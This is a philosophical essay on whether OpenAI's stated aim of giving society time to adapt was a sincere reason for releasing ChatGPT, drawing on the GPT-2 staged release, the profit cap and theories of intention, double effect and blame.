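A landlord who puts cameras in the hallway might tell his tenants they are there to stop burglars. His explanation could be untrue in several ways. He may have thought of burglars only when a tenant complained about the cameras. He may have worried about burglars for years but bought the cameras to catch tenants who sublet their rooms. Or he may have wanted to catch subletters but convinced himself the cameras were for burglars. In that case he isn't lying, but burglars still had nothing to do with his decision.

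OpenAI's defence works only if, before releasing ChatGPT, people at the company wanted to give the public time to adapt, and that wish was part of why they released it. The wish also can't have been a rationalisation, meaning a reason they came to believe because it suited what they were doing anyway.

Rationalisation is the hardest of these to detect. The philosopher Alfred Mele argued in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) that people usually deceive themselves without lying to themselves. They want something to be true, so they notice the evidence for it and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it. An engineer whose shares gain value with each successful product can sincerely find the arguments for releasing products convincing. One warning sign is that people find a new argument, instead of changing course, when the old one stops supporting what they want to do.

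### How a company can intend something

Peter French gave an influential account of corporate intention in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). A company has a structure that determines who may decide what, and policies that those people are supposed to follow. When employees use that structure to carry out a policy, French argued, the company acts for the policy's reasons, even if some employees care only about their bonuses.

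Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's view can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose three managers agree to release a chatbot only if it is safe enough and the public will learn from it. Anna thinks both are true. Ben thinks it is safe but that nobody will learn from it. Carla thinks people will learn from it but that it isn't safe. Two of the three consider it safe and two expect people to learn, but Ben and Carla both oppose the release. If the company votes on each question separately, it will release the chatbot for reasons that only Anna fully accepts.

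A protective policy that existed before the launch, along with some sign that it guided the decision, would be better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than one person's motives. Neither Altman's private hopes nor an employee's wish to get rich can prove whether the company was sincere.

### Buying time with GPT-2

OpenAI had a protective policy by 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says that holding the model back would give AI researchers more time to discuss the implications of such systems. When OpenAI released a somewhat larger version in May, it explained that people needed time to assess each model and its effects on society before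 the next one was released.

A half-sized version followed in August and the full model in November. By then other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give others a complete example of a staged release to learn from. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by outside scholars, described the small first release as an attempt to gain time, including time for society to adapt.

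OpenAI was concerned about adaptation before ChatGPT succeeded. It spent nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages and shared the larger versions early with outside researchers who were studying the risks. Some researchers dismissed its initial decision to withhold the full model as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review (2019), and the decision did win OpenAI headlines. But a publicity stunt would not have required the months of work that followed the February announcement.

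OpenAI also expected that holding GPT-2 back would limit how many organisations reproduced it at first, and it considered how soon others might do so before it released the May version. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It also reported that teams at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had adopted similar staged releases, so at least in this case, other developers had copied its caution.

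In 2019 OpenAI withheld its best model to give people time, and by 2023 it was using the same reason to defend releasing one. The two positions are compatible, since a developer can release small versions and wait between them. With GPT-2, however, waiting was the main point. After ChatGPT, OpenAI still released models in steps but waited much less between them, and people could use GPT-4 through Bing within ten weeks.

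### What OpenAI wrote at the time

In the ChatGPT announcement, OpenAI said it wanted users' help in understanding "novel risks and possible mitigations", and it ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its models. It also said that lessons from earlier models had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards.

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it did not mention giving the public time to adapt or helping governments to regulate. This omission may mean little, because product announcements seldom discuss social policy and OpenAI expected few people to read this one. Still, OpenAI gave society's need for time as a reason both before the release, in 2019, and after it, in February 2023.

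In the February statement, Altman thanked ten named people for reviewing drafts. They included Nate Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. This is some evidence of sincerity. A company that was inventing a pretext would have little reason to show it to Soares, who was likely to attack it and did. (The list also included two Microsoft executives and the head of Airbnb, so Altman wasn't only seeking out critics.)

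The reviewers, though, were commenting on OpenAI's reasons for early release, not on the launch itself. One of them, Helen Toner, says she learned of the launch from social media. OpenAI may have consulted her about the reasons but not the launch because it worked out its full argument only after ChatGPT became famous. Or it may have believed the argument all along but thought the chatbot too minor to mention to the board.

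### The dispute over GPT-2's history

In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed this to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped to write the GPT-2 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, publicly accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that none of it depended on expecting a sudden leap. He worried that OpenAI was making caution look alarmist, and that it would "just keep shipping" unless those who wanted to delay a release had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

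The 2019 announcement supports Brundage's account. In it, OpenAI wrote about fake news and spam, not a sudden leap to AGI, and by May it was explaining the staged release in terms similar to those it later used for iterative deployment. Altman wrote in April 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 had been misplaced but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. That is closer to Brundage's account, though it could also fit the 2025 version if OpenAI discovered the new policy while acting on the old belief.

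Brundage's criticism is a reason to trust what OpenAI wrote in 2022 more than its leaders' later recollections. If the company could misdescribe its reasons for one release in a way that suited its current policy, it could do the same with ChatGPT. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a similar concern, telling Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be justifying future actions that might not match its past safety standards.

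But Brundage's account is also some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. He was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, and he had left the company and was criticising it when he spoke. If he is right, OpenAI was releasing models in stages to protect people more than three years before ChatGPT.

### Money, chips and the profit cap

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out that learning about safety from products in use also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. Altman wrote of ChatGPT in December 2022 that he would "have to monetize it somehow at some point", and by late January OpenAI had a paid plan for it (Fortune, 2023). Altman had reportedly pushed for the launch both to beat competitors and to see how people would use the chatbot (Briefly, *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*).

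OpenAI's protective aim could have been sincere even if early release also served its commercial interests. But if OpenAI expected a release to be both protective and profitable, we can infer little from its decision to go ahead about which reason mattered more.

OpenAI's spending on computing power is more troubling, because Altman had argued that AGI would be safer if it arrived before too much unused computing power had built up. Lopatto and Field (2026) report that he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that after ChatGPT "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", both for research and for public use of its models. He said OpenAI had raised about $175 billion in total investment. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that developing commercial products required computing power but it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont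 Exedra.

Altman may have sincerely decided that unused computing power was less dangerous than he had thought. In April 2026 he promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but the document containing that promise did not mention his earlier worry. OpenAI does seem to be rationalising here, because it kept building quickly after one of its reasons for doing so had become awkward.

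Altman had also cited OpenAI's profit cap as a safeguard. He wrote in February 2023 that limiting shareholders' returns kept the company from trying to "capture value without bound" and risking the release of something catastrophically dangerous. Under the original 2019 terms, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

In May 2025 Altman told employees that the profit cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI removed it in a restructuring that left the nonprofit in formal control. Musk asked the court to undo the restructuring, which Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) says OpenAI completed in October 2025. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge dismissed his claims after an advisory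 jury sided with OpenAI, but the verdict didn't settle why OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Altman's explanation is hard to reconcile with the purpose he had given for the cap. If unlimited profits might tempt a company to release something dangerous, more competitors would strengthen that temptation. His point about competition explains why a cap makes it harder to attract investors, but not why OpenAI no longer needed protection from its own incentives.

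Still, the profit cap was in place when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and a company that cared only about money would have had little reason to adopt it. Its removal suggests that OpenAI's protective commitments weakened under competition more than it suggests that they were false from the start.

### When protection and profit conflict

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He may do this because it is right or because cheating would drive customers away. We can't tell which by watching him while honesty is good for business. We would need to know what he would do if honesty cost him money.

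We can ask the same about OpenAI. Would it have released a chatbot that helped people prepare for AI but lost money? And would it have released one that made money but left people less prepared? The table shows what each pair of answers would mean.

| | Would hold back a profitable but harmful chatbot | Would release a profitable but harmful chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Would release a protective chatbot at a loss** | Protection decides | Either reason is enough |
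| **Would not release a protective chatbot at a loss** | It needs both reasons | Profit decides |

A company can be sincere even if it would release a product early only when doing so was both protective and profitable. Parents who open a nursery because their town lacks one really do want to help other families, even if they couldn't afford to run it at a loss. It is more worrying if either reason alone would be enough, because the company's wish to protect people, though real, wouldn't stop it from releasing something profitable that harmed them.

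The ChatGPT launch is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's protective intention was sincere, because most of the company's staff expected little from the release. A free chatbot with at most 100,000 users would have made almost no money and prepared few people for AI. It could reliably provide only feedback, which helps make a chatbot both safer and easier to sell.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2 is slightly better evidence of sincerity. The company put up with accusations of hype to keep the model from the public, but it probably gave up little money by doing so. Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that when OpenAI developed its GPT models, nobody had a sense that they could be commercial products (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

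By 2023, caution could cost OpenAI a lot of money, and its record was mixed. It spent six months making GPT-4 safer but did not wait the further six months that its forecasters had linked to a slower race. It also promised 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team that Leike co-led. That promise was a nearly ideal test of sincerity, because computing power used for safety experiments can't serve customers at the same time. According to Nolan, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never kept the promise.

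Murati also testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). This testimony does not directly concern the ChatGPT launch, but it makes Altman's account of his reasons harder to rely on. Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

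The pauses of 2026, which OpenAI says were costly, count as evidence of its sincerity. But they followed the attack on Hugging Face, when another incident could have driven away customers and brought more lawsuits, so OpenAI may also have had a self-interested reason to pause.

### The charitable and the cynical reading

On the charitable reading, OpenAI had worried about dangerous races since 2018 and had released GPT-2 in stages so that people could prepare. It released ChatGPT under the same policy, using a weaker model than the one it already had. Altman said this was partly to avoid shocking people with GPT-4 and the chat interface at the same time. The product was free, and few people at OpenAI expected it to matter commercially. OpenAI then needed far more money than anyone had foreseen, and its competitors had no profit caps, so it made compromises in order to keep influencing how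 AI developed. On this reading, its compromises in 2025 don't show that it was insincere in 2022.

On the cynical reading, OpenAI asked for patience when it had nothing to sell and began to favor early release once it had a product. It started charging within months, and published its full protective argument only when it had a success to defend. After that, it gave up safety whenever safety became expensive. The Superalignment team did not get the chips it was promised, investors got rid of the cap on their returns, and OpenAI described its most careful release as an overreaction. This reading requires only that the company accepted arguments for growth more readily than arguments against it, not that anyone lied.

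The cynical reading is more convincing about OpenAI after ChatGPT than before it. The GPT-2 record makes it likely that OpenAI sincerely wanted to give society time, and its later compromises don't change that. But it's much less clear that OpenAI launched ChatGPT for this reason. The announcement suggests that the company mainly wanted feedback, and the best evidence for a broader protective aim is Altman's memory of why he released the weaker model first.

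Messages from November 2022 could settle much of this, especially if they showed OpenAI's leaders discussing what the public or governments would learn from ChatGPT. A pre-launch draft of the February argument would also help, as would proof that OpenAI had cancelled a product because the public wasn't ready, despite expecting it to be profitable. Records of what OpenAI chose to measure that December would be useful too, because a company trying to prepare people for AI would want to know what teachers and officials were learning from ChatGPT, while one that mainly wanted a business could have been satisfied with the number of new users.

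## Do good intentions reduce blame?

Even if a message proved that OpenAI released ChatGPT to protect people, we would still not know how much less to blame it. The doctrine of double effect covers only whether the launch was permissible, so we have to ask separately how the company's intentions affect its blame.

### Three laboratories

In a thought experiment, three laboratories in separate worlds release the same chatbot on the same day to the same number of users. In each world, rivals panic, cut short their safety tests and bring forward the release of their next models. The laboratories differ in what they wanted and in how much care they took beforehand.

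| | Why it releases the chatbot | Why it stops at 100,000 users | What it does about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racer** | To make rivals hurry, because it also sells them chips | A waiting list will create excitement | Hopes they will panic |
| **Careful** | To give people time to adapt to AI | Outside experts said a small release would alarm rivals less | Asks how they might react, and plans to delay its next model if they hurry |
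| **Careless** | To give people time to adapt to AI | It has run out of chips | Never thinks about them |

Most people would blame Racer most and Careful least. It is harder to say how much less blame Careless deserves than Racer, because Careless meant well but did nothing to prevent the harm.

### Why intentions may not decide what is permissible

McMahan (2009) writes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that until about 1970, most moral philosophers thought an agent's intention could affect whether an act was permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson became one of the best-known critics of that view. In an example that Holton quotes, a doctor asks a hospital official whether he can legally give a dying patient the fatal dose of morphine the patient has requested. The official replies that she can't tell until she knows what he would intend by injecting it.

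Thomson found this absurd. The patient's illness, pain and wishes are the same whatever the doctor intends. If the doctor dislikes the patient and looks forward to being rid of him, that is a serious moral fault, but the patient should not have to wait in pain for a kinder doctor.

T. M. Scanlon developed the argument in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. He imagines a commander who asks the prime minister whether a raid on a munitions plant would be permissible, given that it would also kill civilians and so weaken support for the war. The prime minister would want to know how important the plant was and how many people would die, but it would be strange to ask which of these results the commander hoped for.

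Scanlon thinks intention seems to matter because people confuse two uses of a moral principle. We use it to decide what to do and, afterwards, to criticise how somebody decided. If a man breaks a promise to make money, we may criticise him for putting money first. But breaking the promise was wrong because he had made it.

The hardest cases for Scanlon's view are set in a hospital. In the first, five patients could survive on the medicine that one sicker patient needs, and everybody agrees that the doctors may give it to the five. In the second, the five need organs, and the sixth patient will die and leave healthy organs if the doctors withhold his medicine. Everyone Scanlon asked thought withholding it would be wrong. The obvious explanation is that the doctors intend the patient to die only in the organ case. Scanlon instead argues that the duty to treat a patient has an exception when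 other people need the same medicine, but not when they would benefit from his death.

A similar argument applies to the laboratories. The public's need for time to adapt might justify some risk of a race, but a chip-seller's profits could not. If Careful's release gives people enough extra time to justify the risk, though, so does Racer's. If Racer's lawyers had made it take every precaution that Careful took, Scanlon would have to say that both releases were permissible or that neither was.

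Scanlon could still condemn Careless. In his view, even a raid on a military target is permissible only if the attackers take enough care to limit civilian deaths. Careless exposed the public to a danger without finding out how large it was, like a driver who crosses a junction without looking. Checking for danger is an action, so Scanlon can require it without a rule about intentions.

### What an act means

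Scanlon did think intentions mattered. His 2008 book *Moral Dimensions* distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning. Gibbard's *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts* illustrates the difference with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only because it will be good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but his reason shows how little he cares about the man.

Lillehammer (2010) explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* that an act's meaning is the significance that the agent's reasons have for the agent and for other people. On this account, to blame someone is to conclude that their reasons reveal an attitude that damages their relations with others, and to change your attitude towards them accordingly. Blame need not involve anger or punishment. If you learn that a friend has been using you for your contacts, you may just stop confiding in him.

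Blame of this kind would differ among the three laboratories. A government that learned what Racer wanted would have good reason to stop sharing information with it and to suspect its future proposals. It might stay on good terms with Careless, which meant well, but not trust it with work that requires caution.

Scanlon also allowed that intentions sometimes affect permissibility indirectly. They can help predict what a person will do next, so a regulator might reasonably refuse Racer a licence for fear of its later releases. They also matter when people deal with somebody because they believe he has certain aims. In one of Scanlon's examples, a woman listens to a close friend describe his election strategy without telling him that she plans to run for the same post. She does wrong by letting him continue, because he would not confide in her if he knew her plans.

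If Racer recruits schools and civil servants by falsely telling them that it wants to help society prepare, it wrongs them in a similar way, even if the release does more good than harm. OpenAI's public explanation of early release therefore creates a separate duty to be truthful to the people who cooperated with the company because of that explanation.

### How defenders of double effect reply

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that Thomson's objection misunderstands the doctrine of double effect. He distinguishes types of act from the particular acts that individuals perform. On his reading, someone applying the doctrine to the hospital case would ask whether relieving pain in a way that hastens death is justified as a type of act. The answer does not depend on the character of the doctor on duty, so the patient would not have to wait for a kinder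 doctor.

This makes the doctrine more plausible but also brings its conclusions closer to Scanlon's. If permissibility depends on whether the good of early release could justify a race as a side effect, Racer's private hopes no longer make its release impermissible.

Cavanaugh's *Double-effect Reasoning Defended* (2014) makes fewer concessions. Cavanaugh discusses Scanlon's example of a woman who can rescue a man she hates. She would gladly let him die, but his heir is her political opponent and would spend the inheritance on a campaign, so she saves him. Scanlon argued that people cannot simply choose which considerations to see as reasons. He thought a defender of double effect would therefore have to tell her not to rescue the man, because she could do so only for a bad reason.

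Cavanaugh replies that nobody has to tell her that. Aquinas considered a man who is obliged to give to the poor but would do so only out of vanity. The man does wrong whether or not he gives, but he ought to give. Similarly, the woman must rescue her enemy, even though her act is bad in some respects. Cavanaugh finds this unsurprising because a defective agent produces defective acts, just as a bad artist produces bad art.

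He also points out that people normally apply double effect to optional acts. This helps his case against Racer. Nobody is obliged to release a chatbot, so it isn't absurd to tell a company to wait until it can release one for a better reason. But if the release would have protected people, they lose that protection because of a motive that makes no difference to them. Thomson made the same complaint about the patient.

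Intentions seem most clearly relevant when they determine what kind of act someone performs. In Lillehammer's example, a man tells your friends, in front of you, that judges threw you out of the first round of a talent contest. The story is true and would have come out anyway, but he tells it to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks the intention to humiliate is enough to explain why this is wrong. A product release is different because we can identify it as a release and describe its effects without knowing why the company made it.

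*Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) gives a case closer to the launch. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can turn it onto a track where it will kill a politician whose policies you think are harmful. Moschella holds that you may turn it to save the five, but not if you are also trying to get rid of the politician. Thomson and Scanlon would say that the five have the same claim to rescue whatever you intend, and that wanting the politician dead only makes you a worse person.

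Both sides of this dispute can agree that Racer deserves more blame than Careful, so we don't need to settle it to answer the question of blame. They disagree about whether Racer's motive also makes its release wrong, which would matter more to an official deciding whether to allow the release.

### What regard did the agent show?

P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), connected blame to the attitudes people show each other. He observed that if somebody accidentally steps on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt. But you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. Philosophers call theories that follow this idea quality-of-will theories. These theories hold that excuses like "she didn't know" and "he slipped" work by showing that the person had no ill will and was not indifferent to the harm.

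Nomy Arpaly developed a theory of this kind in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). One of her main examples is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being, even though he would describe his conduct as theft. In her view, credit or blame depends on which considerations move a person, and people can be mistaken about what moves them.

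Arpaly's point also applies to admirable principles. A company could sincerely believe in protecting the public and still give the public's safety little weight in its decisions. Sincerity shows that its leaders are not lying about their values. To judge their regard for other people, we also have to look at what they notice, check and are willing to give up.

Racer does badly on this test because it treats a danger to the public as a business opportunity. Careful does well because it thought about the people it might harm, tried to reduce the danger and was ready to change its plans. If it still misjudged the balance of benefits and risks, it deserves little or no blame.

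Carelessness is harder to judge. Perhaps OpenAI's staff cared about the public but were tired and forgot to consider rivals, as a loving parent might forget to fasten a child's seat belt. Or perhaps their concern was shallow. We could learn more from what they did remember. If they spent two weeks checking whether the chatbot infringed a patent and never spent an hour on how rivals would react, they were capable of care but used it only for the company's interests.

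OpenAI's protective aim clears it of Racer's worst fault, wanting the race. It doesn't answer the complaint that OpenAI exposed people to a danger without checking. Suppose a doctor rushes a new vaccine to a village during an epidemic without reading the leaflet, which warns against giving it to pregnant women. Her devotion to her patients shows that she is no poisoner, but a pregnant patient can still blame her for not reading the leaflet.

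Careless's aim may even make its neglect harder to excuse. It released the chatbot to give people time, but a race might take that time away. Careless ignored its rivals and so failed to check whether its plan would work. A laboratory that released a model to help chemists could at least say that the AI race had nothing to do with its purpose.

Careless would be even worse if it had noticed the danger and gone ahead without a good enough reason, because it would then be reckless rather than negligent. Moschella compares two arsonists who both regret a death but want the money. Alan is paid to burn down a house and does so knowing that a person inside will die. Bobby is paid to kill the person and does it by burning down the house. Although Moschella firmly defends double effect, she considers the two equally culpable, because callous disregard for a side effect can be as bad as intending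 harm, or worse.

A reckless version of Careless would be less culpable than Alan because it accepts the danger for the public's sake and not for money. But it could not claim that the race just happened to it. In *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, Roughley argues that people accept the side effects of their choices as well as foreseeing them. A woman who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing she may have a terrible hangover, accepts that risk as part of her choice. Roughley thinks we should judge people's responsibility for such effects partly by how likely they believed the effects to be, and should evaluate their attitudes separately.

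By this reasonable standard, Racer deserves more blame than Careless. Both laboratories impose an unjustified risk, but Racer also wants the harm. Careless's good intentions do not much reduce its blame for imposing the risk. They would reduce it more if they explained the lapse, as fear for a dying neighbour might explain why somebody drove too fast. But Careless faced no emergency and could have taken another week to think.

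OpenAI resembled Careless when it launched ChatGPT, at least on the published evidence, but had become somewhat more like Careful by the time it released GPT-4.

### What experiments on blame have found

Psychologists have tested how people judge unintended harm. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) described a company chairman to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants profit. They start the program, and it harms the environment. The other version is the same except that the program helps the environment.

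Most people who read about harm (82%) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally, although his reason for acting was the same. Knobe found a similar gap when he asked 42 people about an army lieutenant who cared only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into enemy fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but only 30% said he had rescued them intentionally when it took them out of danger. Across both experiments, blame for harm averaged 4.8 out of 6, while praise for help averaged only 1.4.

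These results support Delaney's warning against letting our judgment of the launch decide whether OpenAI intended the race. But the participants may not have been irrational. The chairman is equally indifferent in both stories, and indifference to harm is a fault, while indifference to a benefit only fails to earn praise. A quality-of-will theory would therefore predict praise and blame ratings much like the ones participants gave, but it would not predict that people would call the harm intentional.

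In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) separated what an agent wanted from what she expected. In one of his stories, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The story has eight versions, which vary whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will burn it, and whether it is burned or her partner lets go and is not injured. Cushman wrote eight sets of stories like this and put them online, where 160 people answered each question on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

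| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How wrong was it?** | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| **Was it permissible or forbidden?** | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| **How much blame does she deserve?** | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| **How much punishment?** | 38% | 30% | 20% |

When people judged blame, Jenny's beliefs mattered far more than her wishes. Cushman gives the example that it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisonous, even if you have no wish to hurt them. These results suggest that a laboratory would persuade people more by saying it never expected a race than by saying it never wanted one.

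The results also support the distinction between permissibility and blame, because the outcome influenced judgments of blame much more than judgments of permissibility. But participants considered the agent's wishes when judging permissibility, which Thomson and Scanlon think people should not do.

Cushman's stories do not fully match any of the three laboratories. When Jenny doesn't want to hurt her partner, she only wants to finish the weld, so the experiment does not measure how much credit people give for a protective aim. When she doesn't expect a burn, she is confident that the weld is safe. No version describes a welder who, like Careless, ought to have checked.

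Another of Cushman's experiments is relevant to harm that happens through rivals. Jenny's partner lets go of the metal but then picks up another hot piece and gets burned anyway. People blamed Jenny markedly less than when nobody was hurt at all, even when she had been trying to burn her partner. Cushman suggests that an injury makes people look for its cause, and that they tend to blame Jenny less when they find a cause other than her. If so, people who attribute Google's haste to Google may blame OpenAI less than its own conduct warrants.

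Whether someone causes harm as a means or as a side effect seems to influence moral judgments less than philosophers have often assumed. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. People judged it worse to harm somebody as a means, but the difference was much larger when the harm involved personal contact, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley.

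In studies that gave different stories to different people and used a rating scale, the average gap was 0.99 standard deviations with contact and 0.41 without it. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) When the same people judged both kinds of story, the gap was 0.71 with contact and 0.24 without.

In one pair of stories without contact, a trolley can be turned onto a side track that loops back towards five people. In one version, the trolley will kill them unless it hits a man on the loop, whose body stops it. In the other, a boulder behind the man would stop it anyway, so his death is only a side effect. One study found that 56% of people would allow turning the trolley when the man's body was needed to stop it, and 72% when it was not. Two other studies found no difference.

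Releasing a chatbot involved no physical contact with anyone, so most people would probably care only a little whether the race was a means to OpenAI's goal or a side effect. Feltz and May do not show how this would affect blame, because they deliberately left out studies of blame and included only those about what a person ought to do.

People may also reason backwards from a bad result. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026), a review of this research, describes how outcomes can change what people believe about an agent's mind, which then changes their moral judgments. Somebody who sees a dangerous race in 2026 may conclude that OpenAI must have expected it in 2022.

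These experiments can't show how much blame anyone deserves. Even if most people blame an unlucky driver more than an equally careless lucky one, they could be mistaken. It would be especially odd if Jenny became less guilty because her partner later picked up the wrong piece of metal. The experiments are more useful for identifying facts that may distort our own verdict. We can also use them to test a philosopher's claim that a principle matches common sense, and Feltz and May's results are some evidence that double effect does not.

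Ordinary reactions still deserve some weight. Strawson thought we could not understand responsibility without considering the resentment and forgiveness people actually feel. If nearly everyone, after careful thought, refused to excuse a well-meaning but careless doctor, a theory implying that she deserved no blame would probably be missing something.

### Does admitting the danger increase the blame?

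In Cushman's experiments, people's moral judgments depended most on what the agent believed, and OpenAI has written a good deal about what it believed. Its critics can argue that a company that publicly warns of a race owes more care than one that has never thought about it. There are good reasons to accept at least part of this argument.

A person who understands a risk has less excuse for creating it. A forest ranger who lights a fire in a dry forest can't claim, as a hiker might, that he didn't realise how quickly it could spread. He can also take precautions more easily, because he knows where to build the fire and what to keep beside it. And if he tells a group of campers that he will look after the fire, they may go to bed without checking it themselves. Similarly, governments may watch a laboratory less closely if it presents itself as unusually responsible. If they do, the laboratory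 owes them the care they are relying on.

The usual objection is that this punishes candour and discourages companies from consulting forecasters as OpenAI did. Lawyers might also advise laboratories to publish fewer warnings, which would leave the public less informed and no safer. Aviation regulators have faced the same problem. In the United States, pilots who promptly report their own safety violations to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, provided the violations were unintentional.

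We should not blame a laboratory for publishing a warning about a danger, but we can blame it for what it did with that knowledge. Suppose another laboratory, otherwise identical to Careless, knew about the danger of a race, kept quiet and released the same chatbot. It would be at least as culpable as a laboratory that published a warning and then ignored it, because its silence would also have kept other people from preparing. Never having asked about the danger should not greatly reduce Careless's blame either, or companies could best protect themselves from blame by staying ignorant.

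Publishing a warning can also reduce the harm itself, but only if somebody can act on it. A driver who shouts that his brakes have failed helps pedestrians who can jump aside, though he has done much less good if he could have stayed at home. OpenAI deserves credit for giving governments and researchers a chance to respond to the danger of a race, but its warnings did very little to help people who had no say in how fast companies moved.

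Specific knowledge also adds more to a company's blame than general knowledge does. The general worry in OpenAI's 2018 charter therefore adds less than what the company knew by March 2023 about Google's haste.

### Duties that remain when blame is low

Even if Careful deserves no blame, it should not behave as though it had nothing to do with the race. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him by telling him he could not have prevented it, but we would think something was wrong with him if he accepted this too easily. He would want to do something for the family that a bystander would not feel bound to do.

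Causing harm as a side effect creates similar duties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, calling civilian deaths unintended does not show that the people who caused them bear no responsibility. Careful should at least publish what its experts predicted, which precautions it considered, why it rejected some of them and how the results differed from its expectations. This could stop the next laboratory from making the same mistake, and it lets outsiders judge whether Careful took as much care as it believes. OpenAI has done only part of this for GPT-4.

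Repair is harder because nobody can give back the months people lost to the race. Careful could still pay for outside tests, share its safety methods with smaller rivals or help schools and public services catch up. It should probably do more if it made money from the race. A shopkeeper who overcharges customers by honest mistake has to return the money even though nobody blames him. Careless owes more than Careful because it was at fault, and Racer should not keep any profit it made by provoking the panic.

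All three laboratories also have to change course. Careful's decision depended on its belief that a small release would not alarm rivals much. Once it sees them cutting their tests, it loses that reason and must reconsider its next model, which it had planned to delay if this happened. If it releases that model on the original date without a new justification, it will be acting recklessly, however careful it was the first time.
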